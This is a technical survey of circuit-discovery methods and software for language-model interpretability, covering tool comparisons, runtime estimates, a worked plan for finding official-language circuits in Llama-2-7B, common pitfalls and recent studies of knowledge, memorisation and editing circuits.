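Nearly all circuit software loads models through TransformerLens, a library that lets a program read or change any internal value during a run. TransformerLens does not search for circuits itself. In *TransformerLens 3.0*, its maintainer, Larson (2026), announced a new loader that supports 48 architectures and 9,000 models. When it was released in April, the loader could not split a model across several GPUs or load a quantised one, but Larson planned to add both within about three months. Users can choose an ordinary number format, such as 16 or 32 bits. The old loader still works, but the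 next major version will drop it, according to TransformerLens' *Model Tables*.

Switching loaders can change results without producing an error. The old loader rearranged a model's weights without changing its predictions, while the new one keeps the original weights. One of the old steps moved a constant out of each head's output and into a term that all heads in the layer share. Without that step, zero-ablating a head in GPT-2 also removes the constant, so the measured effect can differ from the one reported in older work. The TransformerLens migration guide gives one command, `enable_compatibility_mode()`, that restores the old behaviour.

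| Program | What it does | Models | Upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC code | Tests edges one at a time | TransformerLens models, in practice small ones | Research code from 2023 |
| AutoCircuit | Fast edge patching, EAP and other searches | Mainly GPT-2 sizes | Few recent changes, needs TransformerLens 1 |
| EAP-IG library | EAP, EAP-IG and other searches | TransformerLens models | Research code from 2024 |
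| KnowledgeCircuits | ACDC and EAP-IG for facts | GPT-2 medium and LLaMA2-7B-Chat in its examples | Latest news entry February 2025, recommends PyTorch 1 |
| CircuitKIT | 13 search methods, with tests of the result | More than 200, through TransformerLens 2.18 | Version 1.0.0, July 2026 |
| circuit-tracer | Attribution graphs of features | Gemma-2 2B, Llama-3.2 1B, Qwen-3 from 0.6B to 14B | Released 2025, open to contributions |

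The original ACDC code is mainly useful for reproducing older results. The to-do list in a GitHub copy of the repository, *Automatic Circuit DisCovery*, still includes experiments on neurons and token positions.

AutoCircuit is much faster. *Discursive Circuits* (2025), a study of how models link one sentence to the next, used AutoCircuit's version of EAP on GPT-2 medium, and each search took about one minute for 32 examples. According to AutoCircuit's *edge attribution patching* documentation, it subtracts corrupted values from clean ones, while the original EAP code does the reverse, so every score has the opposite sign. The ranking uses absolute values and stays the same, but anyone who wants to know whether an edge helps or harms the answer should ablate one edge to check what each sign means.

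The older programs, AutoCircuit and KnowledgeCircuits, need separate installations. Ecosyste.ms' record of the AutoCircuit repository, *auto-circuit*, lists PyTorch 2 and a 1.x version of TransformerLens among its requirements, but Yao and colleagues warn that KnowledgeCircuits may fail under PyTorch 2. For a new project, the library that Hanna and colleagues released for EAP-IG is a better starting point than either.

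The feature-level program, *circuit-tracer*, needs a trained transcoder for every MLP, so it works only on the models in the table unless the user trains more transcoders. To save GPU memory, the program keeps most of the transcoders' weights on disk until it needs them. Its developers recommend at least 15 GB of GPU memory for Gemma-2 2B and up to 40 GB for larger models. The program handles one prompt at a time, and there is no standard way yet to combine the graphs for many facts into one mechanism.

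Checking a feature graph can take longer than computing it. *Circuit-Diff* (2026), which edits facts in a model to find where an attribution graph represents them, needed 10.3 GPU-hours for 154,345 patching measurements, or about 25 minutes per edited fact. It ran on a single 48 GB GPU, but the transcoder had 426,000 features, so the program had to load its weights in slices.

### CircuitKIT's running times and stability

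Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) introduced CircuitKIT in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* to replace the separate programs that researchers now have to combine. They tested six of its 13 methods on several model families. The other seven, including RelP and PEAP, have been tested only on GPT-2 with the "John and Mary" task. CircuitKIT's licence allows research use but not commercial use.

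Seth and colleagues ran the six methods on GPT-2 small with 256 examples for the search and 256 for testing. The times below cover the search and two faithfulness tests. One test gives the components outside the circuit corrupted values, and the other sets them to zero.

| Method | Time | Faithfulness, corrupted values | Faithfulness, zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| CD-T | 25 s | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| IBCircuit (trained mask) | 63 s | 0.49 | 0.71 |
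| EAP | 66 s | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| EAP-IG | 87 s | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| EAP-GP | 140 s | 1.00 | 0.22 |
| ACDC | 3,322 s | 0.21 | 0.04 |

ACDC took 38 times as long as EAP-IG. Seth and colleagues attribute its low faithfulness to the way CircuitKIT converted the algorithm's edges into a fixed number of components, so the score is weak evidence about ACDC itself. The perfect scores are less impressive than they look, because those circuits kept 70 per cent of the model's components.

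With EAP-IG, a search took between 86 seconds in GPT-2 small and 366 seconds in Phi-2. Phi-2 has 2.8 billion parameters, about 23 times as many as GPT-2 small, but its search took only about four times as long, probably because GPT-2 small leaves much of the GPU idle.

To measure stability, Seth and colleagues repeated the search on three samples of prompts for each of two tasks in six models. On average, two circuits for the same task and model shared 80 to 92 per cent of the components that appeared in either. Two random selections of 70 per cent of the components would share about 54 per cent by the same measure, so the search is clearly finding something repeatable, but the overlap is less far above chance than it first appears. Because the result concerns whole components, it does not show that a list of a few hundred edges would be equally stable. The ACDC circuits of Bayat Makou and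 colleagues were much less stable in the larger models they tested.

CircuitKIT is convenient for preparing data and comparing methods, but it stores its results as scores for components or neurons. A researcher who wants a map of connections should use the EAP-IG library for the search.

### A worked plan for official languages

Suppose we want to find the circuit for a country's official language in Llama-2-7B, using one A100 with 80 GB of memory. The model has 32 layers with 32 attention heads each, which gives 1,592,881 edges. We assume prompts of about ten tokens and keep all numbers at 32 bits, so the weights take 27 GB.

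To select facts that the model predicts correctly, the researcher runs the prompt "The official language of France is" and its equivalents for 120 countries with a single main official language, and keeps those for which the correct answer ranks first. The benchmark in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) uses only combinations of model and task with at least 75 per cent accuracy, which is a sensible minimum here too. If the correct answer ranks first for 100 of the 120 countries, the relation passes.

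The list should include countries such as Brazil and Austria, whose languages are not named after them. If every example were like France and French, the circuit might only turn a country's name into an adjective.

Each corrupted prompt replaces the country with one that has the same number of tokens and a different language, such as Japan for France. The first tokens of the two answers must differ, or the metric can't distinguish them. In a test of CircuitKIT on another dataset, Seth and colleagues lost about a fifth of their pairs because the token counts did not match. At that rate, about 80 facts would remain, half for the search and half for the test set.

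CircuitKIT can fill in a prompt template from a spreadsheet and drop mismatched pairs. For datasets on Hugging Face, the main public repository for models and data, it also checks whether answers are single tokens and whether the model usually gets them right before the search begins.

A good metric is the logit of the right language minus the logit of the partner's language. (A logit is the score the model gives a token before converting scores into probabilities.) Since both prompts ask for a language, the search may miss the relation heads. A second search could keep the country and change the relation, with "The official currency of France is" as the corrupted prompt if the token counts match.

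Scoring all edges using EAP-IG with five steps takes the equivalent of 16 forward passes per fact, or 640 for 40 facts. Yao and colleagues report three to four minutes, which suggests that this is quick, but they do not give the number of facts. *When Attribution Patching Lies* reports 3.1 seconds per prompt for ordinary attribution patching in Pythia-2.8B. Scaling that up for the larger model and the extra passes gives a more cautious estimate of about 20 minutes. The same study found that correcting only the scores that look unreliable would add at most 20 per cent to the time EAP takes.

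In CircuitKIT, `eap-ig` is the usual version of EAP-IG, and `eap-ig-activations` is a slower version that blends internal activations. Based on the pass counts in *MIB* (2025), the slower version would need about 32 times as many passes here.

If the scores seem unstable, using more steps is practical. In Wu and Barez's tests on Llama-3.2-1B, going from five steps to 20 raised the time per question from 4.3 to 9.5 seconds, including the evaluation of the circuits.

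To check stability, the researcher repeats the search on two new samples, drawn with replacement from the same 40 facts.

The researcher measures the effects of the 500 highest-scoring edges exactly by ablating them one at a time, and does the same for 300 edges chosen at random from the rest. If some of the random edges have effects as large as those on the shortlist, the shortlist is too short. The researcher then ranks the 500 by measured effect. Some will have no measured effect despite their high EAP-IG scores, either because the estimate was wrong or because the model has a backup. Removing all of these from the circuit at once shows which explanation is more likely. If the circuit gets worse, at least some of them were backups.

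This step takes 800 passes, each on a batch of 40 prompts. Each pass needs about 5.4 trillion operations, and an A100 can do up to 19.5 trillion per second at 32-bit precision, so half a second per pass is a reasonable assumption.

**Circuit size sweep.** The last step tests ten circuit sizes, from 100 to 100,000 edges, on the 40 held-out facts. EAP-IG sets the order of edges after the first 500. At each size, the program runs the circuit alone, the model without the circuit, and ten random circuits, making 120 passes across the ten sizes. These passes take longer because the program must rebuild every component's input, so the budget allows one second for each.

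Building the circuits should take almost no time. Wu and Barez found that taking the highest-scoring edges took less than 0.1 seconds at any size. Adding edges one by one so that the circuit stays connected took 24 seconds for 10,000 edges and 12 minutes for 300,000. Taking the highest-scoring edges and then deleting dead ends is enough here.

In the table, a run means the equivalent of one forward pass on one fact.

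| Step | Runs | Time | GPU memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check 120 countries | 120 | under 1 min | 28 GB |
| Score all edges | 640 | 4–20 min | 37 GB |
| Repeat on two samples | 1,280 | 8–40 min | 37 GB |
| Ablate 800 edges | 32,000 | 7 min | 35 GB |
| Test ten sizes | 4,800 | 2 min | 42 GB |
| **Whole plan** | 38,840 | 22–70 min | 42 GB |
| **ACDC, one threshold** | 63.7 million | 18 days | 42 GB |

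The ACDC row assumes that each edge takes one pass of one second, on the same 40 facts. Skipping edges that can no longer affect the output would shorten the search, and trying three thresholds would roughly triple it. ACDC's circuit would still need the final tests. The faster plan would finish in about six hours even if its estimates are too low by a factor of five.

The memory figures assume that the EAP-IG search processes ten prompts at a time, needs about 100 MB for each token position, and does not compute gradients for the model's weights. The search never uses those gradients, and storing them would take another 27 GB. This may explain much of the 57 GB that Yao and colleagues report for a model of the same size.

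### Common faults and how to recognise them

Misaligned tokens are easy to miss because the program often runs without an error. EAP-IG subtracts the two prompts' values position by position. If one country has one token and its partner has three, the program compares some words with the wrong counterparts. The scores then reflect differences in position as well as country, and edges from the input embedding may dominate the ranking. The simplest check is to print the tokens of a few pairs side by side. The answer token can also be wrong, since many tokenizers distinguish "French" with a space before it from "French" without one. With the wrong token, the measured probability is close to zero even though the model writes the right answer.

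Newer models often share keys and values between heads. Llama-3-8B has 32 query heads per layer but only eight key heads and eight value heads, so every four query heads share one of each. Software written for models with a separate key head and value head for each query head may stop with an error about mismatched sizes. Other programs copy the shared keys and values for every query head. Wu and Barez appear to have done this, since they count 1,592,881 edges for this model, and the graph would have 805,681 without the copies.

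The copies let a search change the key for one query head without changing it for the other three, although in the real model all four would change together. A single shared connection can therefore appear as four weaker ones, some of which may fall below the cut-off. With EAP or EAP-IG, adding the four signed scores gives the estimate for the shared connection. Llama-2-7B doesn't have this complication, so it is a good model for a first attempt.

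Memory problems usually show up as a crash during the backward pass. At 100 MB per token position, the 53 GB left after loading the weights holds about 530 positions, enough for 53 ten-token prompts or one 530-token passage. One long prompt can also cause a crash if the program pads the rest of the batch to its length. Attention weights take little space for short prompts, but their size grows with the square of the prompt length and reaches about 16 GB for a 2,000-token passage. The remedy is to use smaller batches and average the scores. *Discursive Circuits* processed one example at a time even with GPT-2 medium on 48 GB GPUs.

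Attribution graphs have the same problem. In circuit-tracer, the number of active features grows in proportion to input length, and the table of connections between them grows faster. Users can limit how many features the program includes.

Reduced precision can hide small effects even at 16 bits. Many models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that, between 16 and 32, can represent only multiples of 0.125. If the logit for "French" is about 20, an edge that changes it by 0.03 will usually appear to do nothing. When this happens, many edges typically have a measured effect of exactly zero, and the rest have effects that are multiples of the same small number. Running the ablations at 32 bits solves this, and a 7-billion-parameter model still fits on the GPU.

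A threshold copied from another task can produce a nearly empty circuit or one that includes most of the model. The meaning of a threshold of 0.01 depends on whether the metric is a log-probability, a difference in logits or a KL divergence. Even with the same metric, individual effects tend to be smaller when more edges contribute to the task. Choosing a number of edges instead avoids the problem of units, but that number doesn't carry over between tasks either. Wu and Barez tested circuits of 50 to 2,000 edges for the "John and Mary" task in GPT-2 small, and up to 300,000 for exam questions in Llama-3.2-1B.

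The word "sparsity" causes similar confusion. In CircuitKIT, setting sparsity to 0.3 removes 30 per cent of the components. A reader who thought 30 per cent remained would underestimate the circuit's size by more than half.

### Which method to use

| Situation | Method | Software | What to expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model, such as GPT-2 small | EAP-IG, then ACDC for comparison | EAP-IG library and ACDC code, or CircuitKIT for both | About a minute for EAP-IG and an hour for ACDC |
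| Many relations in a 7B model | EAP-IG, then exact ablation of the top few hundred edges | EAP-IG library | 17 to 55 hours for 47 relations with the plan above |
| One prompt | EAP-IG on the prompt and nine paraphrases, keeping the most faithful circuit | EAP-IG library | About two minutes in a 1B model |
| Feature-level map | Attribution graph with existing transcoders, then patching | circuit-tracer | 15 to 40 GB of GPU memory, and extra time for patching |

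## What the cost has kept researchers from studying

The main table of Yao and colleagues lists 14 circuits, which would have taken one GPU 14 to 28 days at one to two days per relation. They worked with GPT-2 medium and GPT-2 large, and ran preliminary experiments on the 1.1-billion-parameter TinyLLaMA. Faster methods have since let researchers follow circuits through training and find a separate circuit for each of thousands of facts, though mostly in models with fewer than ten billion parameters.

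### Conclusions drawn from a few cases

Yao and colleagues tested recall on 14 relations but had much less evidence for their conclusions about how models behave. They attribute hallucination to a mover head that is missing or selects the wrong answer, and their main example is the prompt about Malaysia's currency.

They also studied knowledge editing, which changes a fact stored in a model without retraining the model from scratch. Their main example was "Platform Controller Hub was created by", which GPT-2 medium should complete with "Intel". One method, ROME, makes a small targeted change to the weights of one MLP. After this edit, the mover head L15H3 carried "Intel" instead of "controller" to the last position. The other method fine-tunes a single MLP. After that edit, the MLP added "Intel" directly to the residual stream. With either edit, the model also output "Intel" as the creator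 of Windows Server.

For multi-hop questions, which require combining two facts, Yao and colleagues worked through the case of the designer Thierry Mugler. They edited a model to change his home country from France to China, then asked it for the capital and the currency of his home country. The edited model answered "China". They found that a mover head that had carried the final answer before the edit now carried "China".

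The evidence on in-context learning, where an example in the prompt helps the model answer, is broader. Yao and colleagues found that new attention heads joined the circuit when the prompt included an example. Across five relations, ablating these heads lowered the model's score by 12 to 34 points, compared with at most 7.5 points for random heads. Only one of the five relations, people's occupations, belongs to their factual category.

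Computing time explains only part of this narrow coverage. Eight GPUs could have searched all 47 relations in the dataset in 6 to 12 days, but GPT-2 medium recalls too few facts for some of them. In ten relations it gets fewer than 15 facts right, even when the correct answer only has to be among its ten most probable tokens. It gets only one right for the past tense of verbs. A faster search would have allowed more worked cases and larger models, but it could not have found a meaningful circuit for every relation in GPT-2 medium.

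### Following a circuit through training

A single circuit describes a model at one moment, so to see how a model acquires a fact, researchers have to repeat the search on many checkpoints, the copies saved during training. Ou, Yao and colleagues (2025) did this with EAP-IG in *How Do LLMs Acquire New Knowledge?*. They used ChatGPT to invent people with a birth date, city, university, degree subject and employer, turned these details into text, and continued training GPT-2 small, GPT-2 medium, TinyLlama and Phi-1.5 on it. Because the people were fictional, the models could not have learned about them earlier.

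They compared two kinds of new knowledge and three levels of frequency with which a person appeared in the text, making five groups. With one search per group, even ten checkpoints of GPT-2 medium would have required 50 searches, or 50 to 100 days with ACDC.

To measure how a circuit changes, Ou and colleagues turned the edge scores into shares of the total and calculated their entropy:

P(e) = |S(e)| / Σ |S(e′)|, summed over all edges e′ in the circuit

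H = −Σ P(e) · log P(e)

The entropy is high when many edges matter about equally and low when a few dominate. For example, 8,000 equally important edges give 13 bits, and 1,000 give 10. In all four models, entropy fell quickly at first and then more slowly. The turning point came at epoch 7 in GPT-2 small, epoch 4 in GPT-2 medium and epoch 1 in the other two models. (An epoch is one pass through the training text.) Ou and colleagues call the period before this point "formation" and the period after it "optimisation".

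As the circuits formed in the two GPT-2 models, mover heads appeared in the middle and later layers, which had contained almost none, and the share of relation heads fell. The circuits' components then stayed fairly stable, but recall kept improving. Ou and colleagues conclude that the later layers first learn to extract an answer and that earlier layers then supply richer information about the subject.

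Researchers tested how much the connections in GPT-2 small matter by applying the list of edges from one checkpoint to all the others. Edges from after the turning point eventually performed 54 per cent better on average than edges from before it. But every fixed list, including the final one, improved only during optimisation, not during formation. A good set of connections therefore helps only once training has also adjusted the weights of the components it joins.

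Ou and colleagues needed 8,000 edges in GPT-2 small, about a quarter of its graph, to recover over 70 per cent of the model's performance. A circuit of that size is suitable for measuring overall trends, but it is too large for anyone to read edge by edge.

### Facts that depend on the year

Many facts change over time, so a circuit for "the president of South Korea" has to account for the year. Park, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Does Time Have Its Place?*, used EAP-IG to find separate circuits for 1999, 2004 and 2009. They studied facts about athletes' teams, presidents, chief executives and defence, and compared these circuits with circuits for facts that do not depend on a date, such as the colour inside a fruit.

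Two heads in Llama-2-7B-Chat, L15H0 and L18H3, appeared in almost all of the circuits for dated facts and in none of the others. Park and colleagues call them temporal heads and found one in each of Qwen1.5-7B-Chat and Phi-3-mini. They then set these heads' outputs to zero. The first two results columns below give the average probability of the right answer, in per cent, and the last gives the score on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions.

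| Model | Heads ablated | Dated facts | Undated facts | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 2 | 29.7 → 25.6 | 61.8 → 61.7 | 55.4 → 54.9 |
| Qwen1.5-7B-Chat | 1 | 22.4 → 19.8 | 62.7 → 62.6 | 49.7 → 49.5 |
| Phi-3-mini | 1 | 35.4 → 26.0 | 59.8 → 60.6 | 46.8 → 46.2 |

The damage is specific to dated facts, which supports the label, but it is modest. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, the two heads account for about a seventh of the probability of the right answer, so other components must either contribute most of that probability or take over when these heads are missing.

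The heads also responded, though more weakly, when the prompt described the year in words, such as the year of the Athens Olympics. Park and colleagues then recorded the output of L18H3 on prompts the model answered correctly and added it while the model processed a prompt it had gotten wrong. This changed one answer from Vladimir Putin to Dmitry Medvedev, who was president in the year in question. Of the heads they tried, L18H3 worked most often.

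The circuits are less convincing than the heads. For dated facts in Llama-2-7B-Chat, they averaged 87 of 1.6 million edges and scored 55 out of 100 on Park and colleagues' measure of how well a circuit reproduces the model. The ablations and the editing test provide better evidence, and neither requires a complete circuit.

### Text that a model has memorised

Language models sometimes reproduce passages of their training data word for word. In *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery*, Lasy, Knees and Woltran (2025) looked for the circuits responsible for this in GPT-Neo-125M. They gave the model the first 50 tokens of about 16 million Wikipedia passages and kept the 4,047 passages whose next 50 tokens it reproduced exactly.

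They then shortened each prompt until the model stopped following the memorised text. This located the token at which the model either begins to recite or departs from the text, and allowed two experiments. In the first, they looked for the circuit that starts recitation by pairing each shortened prompt with a similar one that the model had not memorised but would continue with the same token. In the second, they looked for the circuit that keeps recitation going by using the same prompt twice, followed once by the memorised token and once by the token the model preferred.

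The circuit for starting recitation had 141 edges and also worked for continuing it. When Lasy and colleagues corrupted this circuit on the continuing task, the share of prompts on which the model chose the memorised token fell from 97 to 12 per cent. The smallest circuit for continuing had only 14 edges and did poorly at starting recitation. Lasy and colleagues suspect that it is an important part of the mechanism but not all of it. It may be so small partly because the two versions of the prompt differ only in their last token, so a few edges that carry information about that token could account for most of the difference in output.

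Both circuits could also stop recitation in other kinds of text. Corrupting the 141 edges lowered the model's accuracy on memorised tokens from 78 to 9 per cent for GitHub code and from 90 to 5 per cent for web pages. Making the model recite was harder. A circuit that only blocks recitation would still be enough to prevent a model from revealing private or copyrighted text. However, the circuits did badly when zeros or averages replaced the corrupted values, so their effect depends heavily on carefully matched prompts.

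### Editing a fact along its circuit

The Mugler example showed one edit failing on multi-hop questions. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) studied the same failure in 3,000 edits and used circuits to correct it. After editing with ROME, GPT-2 XL recalled the new fact 62 per cent of the time but answered only 13 per cent of the multi-hop questions that depended on it.

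The MCircKE method starts with a prompt for a whole chain of facts, such as the head of state of the football coach Fernando Santos's country of citizenship. ChatGPT supplies a corrupted version, in this example about Lionel Messi. EAP-IG scores the edges, and MCircKE keeps the top few thousand as the circuit. It then trains small additions to the weight matrices in this circuit and leaves all other weights unchanged. The table shows the percentage of multi-hop questions that each edited model answered correctly. CaKE, an earlier method, trains the model on extra multi-hop examples.

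| Method | GPT-2 large | GPT-2 XL | GPT-J (6B) | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 15.0 | 12.5 | 23.2 | 39.0 |
| CaKE | 35.0 | 40.5 | 56.3 | 35.4 |
| MCircKE | 50.4 | 49.0 | 59.3 | 46.2 |

A control on 1,000 edits in GPT-2 large suggests that the choice of circuit matters. Training along the discovered circuit gave 68 per cent accuracy on multi-hop questions, compared with 39 per cent for training the whole model and 15 per cent for training along an equal number of random edges. Edits had little effect on unrelated questions. But the search uses a prompt for the entire chain, so these results do not show how well an edit would carry over to an unanticipated question.

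This study would have been impractical with ACDC, because 3,000 circuits would take 625 days at the five hours per prompt that Wu and Barez measured on GPT-2 large. The same number of circuits takes about eight hours at under ten seconds each.

Zhao and colleagues also used exact activation patching, but on components instead of edges. They restored each of GPT-2 large's 720 heads and 36 MLPs in turn, for 100 two-step questions, and measured the effect on the intermediate answer and on the final one. This takes about 151,000 runs, whereas patching every edge would take 162 million. Of the 54 heads with a noticeable effect, 14 mainly affected the intermediate answer, 9 mainly affected the final answer and 31 affected both. The median layer was 23 for the heads that mainly affected the intermediate answer and 31 for those that mainly affected the final answer, so the two steps are roughly ordered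 by layer but not cleanly separated.

### Whether one circuit can serve many facts

If circuits for different facts are similar, a program could store a few and skip most searches. To test whether they are similar, Zhao and colleagues compared all 19,900 pairs of 200 circuits in GPT-2 large. For each pair, they divided the number of components the two circuits share by the number that appear in either. The overlap was substantially greater than for random sets of components of the same sizes. They propose storing representative circuits, using them as a starting point for new edits and refining them for each fact where necessary.

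Yao and colleagues had seen signs that knowledge circuits share components. In GPT-2 medium, the attention head L21H12, which handles information about countries, appears in the circuits for the country a city is in, a person's birthplace and a country's language.

High overlap could have a less useful explanation, which is that the circuits share components that many unrelated tasks use. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) extracted circuits of heads and MLPs for six unrelated or loosely related tasks, from addition to science questions, in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. The EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56 on average. Ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit did. In Llama-3.2-3B, the shared components were mostly MLPs, and the few shared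 heads had general-purpose roles.

Two facts could have similar circuits because both rely on components that the model needs for almost everything. A comparison with random components cannot rule this out. A better control would be circuits for a different task, such as addition. The most direct test would be to edit one fact using another fact's circuit and measure how much accuracy falls.

Li and Subramani compared lists of components, so their result does not answer the question for knowledge circuits defined by edges. Two tasks can use the same heads and MLPs but connect them differently. Zhao and colleagues also measured overlap in components, so their result has the same limitation.

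Circuits of individual neurons were much more specific to a task, but they varied from prompt to prompt. With the same cut-off, neurons that appeared in the circuits for at least half of a task's prompts made up about 4 per cent of a typical prompt's circuit, compared with 89 per cent for heads and MLPs. A stored circuit of neurons would therefore miss most of the neurons in the next prompt's circuit.

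Reuse would also save little time in a small model, where a search takes seconds, but it would be more useful in large models, where Zhao and colleagues warn that even EAP-IG may be too slow for real-time editing.

### Models and tasks that remain rare

Most of the studies in this section used models with at most about 8 billion parameters. Bhaskar and colleagues' search in CodeLlama-13B, among the largest published searches over all of a model's edges, needed 32 GPUs. A 70-billion-parameter model commonly has 80 layers of 64 heads, which gives it about 40 million edges. ACDC would take 15 months to test them at one second each, which is optimistic for a model of that size. EAP-IG would take far less computation, but the model's weights do not fit on one 80 GB GPU. Researchers have built attribution graphs for a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, but they first had to train a transcoder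 for it.

Mixture-of-experts models replace each large MLP with several smaller ones, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. *A theoretical model for task routing in mixture-of-expert transformers* (2026) cites evidence that experts in Qwen 1.5-MoE specialise in pairs such as countries and their capitals, which makes these experts an obvious subject for research on knowledge circuits. Very few, if any, component-level circuits seem to have been published for such models. One difficulty is that the clean and corrupted prompts may go to different experts, so a component that is active on one prompt may have no output on the other. Gradients also describe this switch poorly, because they measure the effect of tiny changes in the input, which usually leave the choice of experts unchanged.

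**Long prompts.** *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering* (2025) looks for the circuits a model uses to answer a question from a retrieved passage when instructed to ignore what it already knows. These prompts are much longer than "The official language of France is", but they test a different skill because the answer is in the prompt. Longer prompts need more memory and make it harder to write a corrupted version that keeps every token in the same position.

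**Answers of several tokens.** Most studies score only one token. Ou and colleagues, for example, rank only the first token of the right answer. This can be misleading if the first token is common to many answers, and it leaves out whatever the model does to finish the name. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) extends EAP-IG to longer answers. A natural metric is the log-probability of the whole answer, which is the sum over its tokens:

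log p(answer) = Σ log p(tᵢ | prompt, t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)

A single run with the answer appended to the prompt gives every term in the sum, so the extra computation is small. Interpreting the resulting circuit is harder, because a circuit for the sum can mix the different mechanisms that produce each token. For example, recalling the start of "Marcelo de Sousa" may depend on knowing who was president of Portugal, while the later tokens may need only the earlier ones.

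**Reasoning traces.** Many models now write out intermediate steps before they answer. Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2026), in *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, studied these steps in artificial logic problems, where letters stand for facts and the prompt includes several solved examples. They first measured the probability four models assigned to each token in a correct solution. The models were least certain when deciding which fact to use, whether to add another and which rule to apply.

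Nguyen and colleagues then looked for the heads responsible for each decision. To study the choice of rule, for example, they gave an unused rule the content of the correct one and replaced the original rule's condition with a fact that did not occur. This changed the correct choice without changing the prompt's length. For each decision, about 3 per cent of the heads, acting at the point where the model had to choose, restored most of the correct behaviour. Ablating these heads sharply lowered performance on two established logic datasets, while ablating the same number of random heads had little effect.

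The researchers left out MLPs, partly because earlier work suggests they mainly store facts. This is a sensible way to reduce computation for problems about letters, but it means the method cannot trace how a model recalls a fact in the middle of its reasoning.

### Is computation the real bottleneck?

The recent studies are good evidence that computation limited earlier research. Researchers began to follow circuits through training and to map thousands of facts after gradient-based methods had cut the search from hours or days to seconds or minutes. Wu and Barez excluded ACDC from their main method because AI systems receive far too many queries to run a five-hour search on each. Computation still limits some studies. Ou and colleagues cite it as one reason they didn't study models above 1.3 billion parameters, and Lasy and colleagues cite it as one reason they tested other kinds of text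 on only one of their two tasks.

Software causes some of the limits that appear to come from computation. Ou and colleagues also left out larger models because these usually share keys and values between heads, which their search method did not support. Park and colleagues left Llama-3-8B out of their main analysis for the same reason, although a less detailed search still found two temporal heads in it. Yao and colleagues had already worked around this in 2024 by copying the shared keys and values for each head of TinyLLaMA.

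Other obstacles would remain even if every search were instant. The most common is the need for matched prompts. *Discursive Circuits*, which traces how GPT-2 medium handles words such as "so" and "but", is an extreme case. EAP made the search about a thousand times faster, but the researchers first needed 27,754 pairs in which a different connecting word required a different continuation. GPT-4o-mini wrote the new continuations after a smaller open model had failed to follow the instructions, and one researcher checked 40 pairs by hand. The researchers also had to fine-tune GPT-2 medium on the task before it showed any behaviour to explain, and the model still got about a fifth of the answers wrong.

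Lasy and colleagues say that most circuit studies cover small, well-defined tasks because such pairs are difficult to write. Facts are among the easier cases, because replacing "France" with "Japan" is enough. *Reason to Rote* (2025), which compares memorised wrong answers with genuine reasoning, avoids writing pairs by using a randomly chosen prompt as the corrupted one. But the prompts in a random pair can differ in several ways at once, so an important edge could carry any of those differences.

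The mix of prompts also affects the result, and even a minority of prompts from a second task can produce a circuit that handles both tasks. Rai and colleagues mixed "John and Mary" sentences with repeated sequences of names. When the sentences made up 30 per cent of the prompts, the circuit's score on the "John and Mary" task was 0.88 of that achieved by a circuit built only for that task. At 40 per cent, the two scores were equal.

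Choosing a metric can matter even more. Lasy and colleagues searched for the smallest circuit that reached at least 85 per cent faithfulness on the task of starting recitation. They scored edges in two ways and measured success in two ways, using either the logit of the memorised token or its lead over the token that the model preferred:

| Edges scored by | Success measured by | Edges needed |
|---|---|---|
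| Lead | Lead | 141 |
| Logit | Lead | 332 |
| Logit | Logit | 1,923 |
| Lead | Logit | 3,769 |

The first and last rows use the same edge scores, and therefore the same ranking, but one circuit is 27 times as large as the other. More computing power cannot determine which circuit is right, because the two rows measure different things. A component that raises the logits of both tokens by the same amount changes each logit but not the lead of one token over the other.

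The choice of search method makes a similar difference. Li and Subramani found that EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task overlapped by only 0.23, less than half the overlap between EAP-IG circuits for different tasks. Both methods are fast enough to run on a thousand prompts per task, so limited computation does not explain the disagreement here.

The last obstacle is that a finished circuit is hard to understand. Yao and colleagues could describe what several heads do in the circuit for France, but they wrote that why the components become active is "still opaque". Park and colleagues needed attention maps, ablations and reworded prompts to argue that a few heads respond to dates and not just to numbers.

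Studies seldom report how long this work takes. If a researcher needs one working day to label and test the main heads in a circuit, 47 relations would take more than nine weeks. With the EAP-IG plan for a 7-billion-parameter model described earlier, the computation for all 47 would take between 17 and 55 hours.
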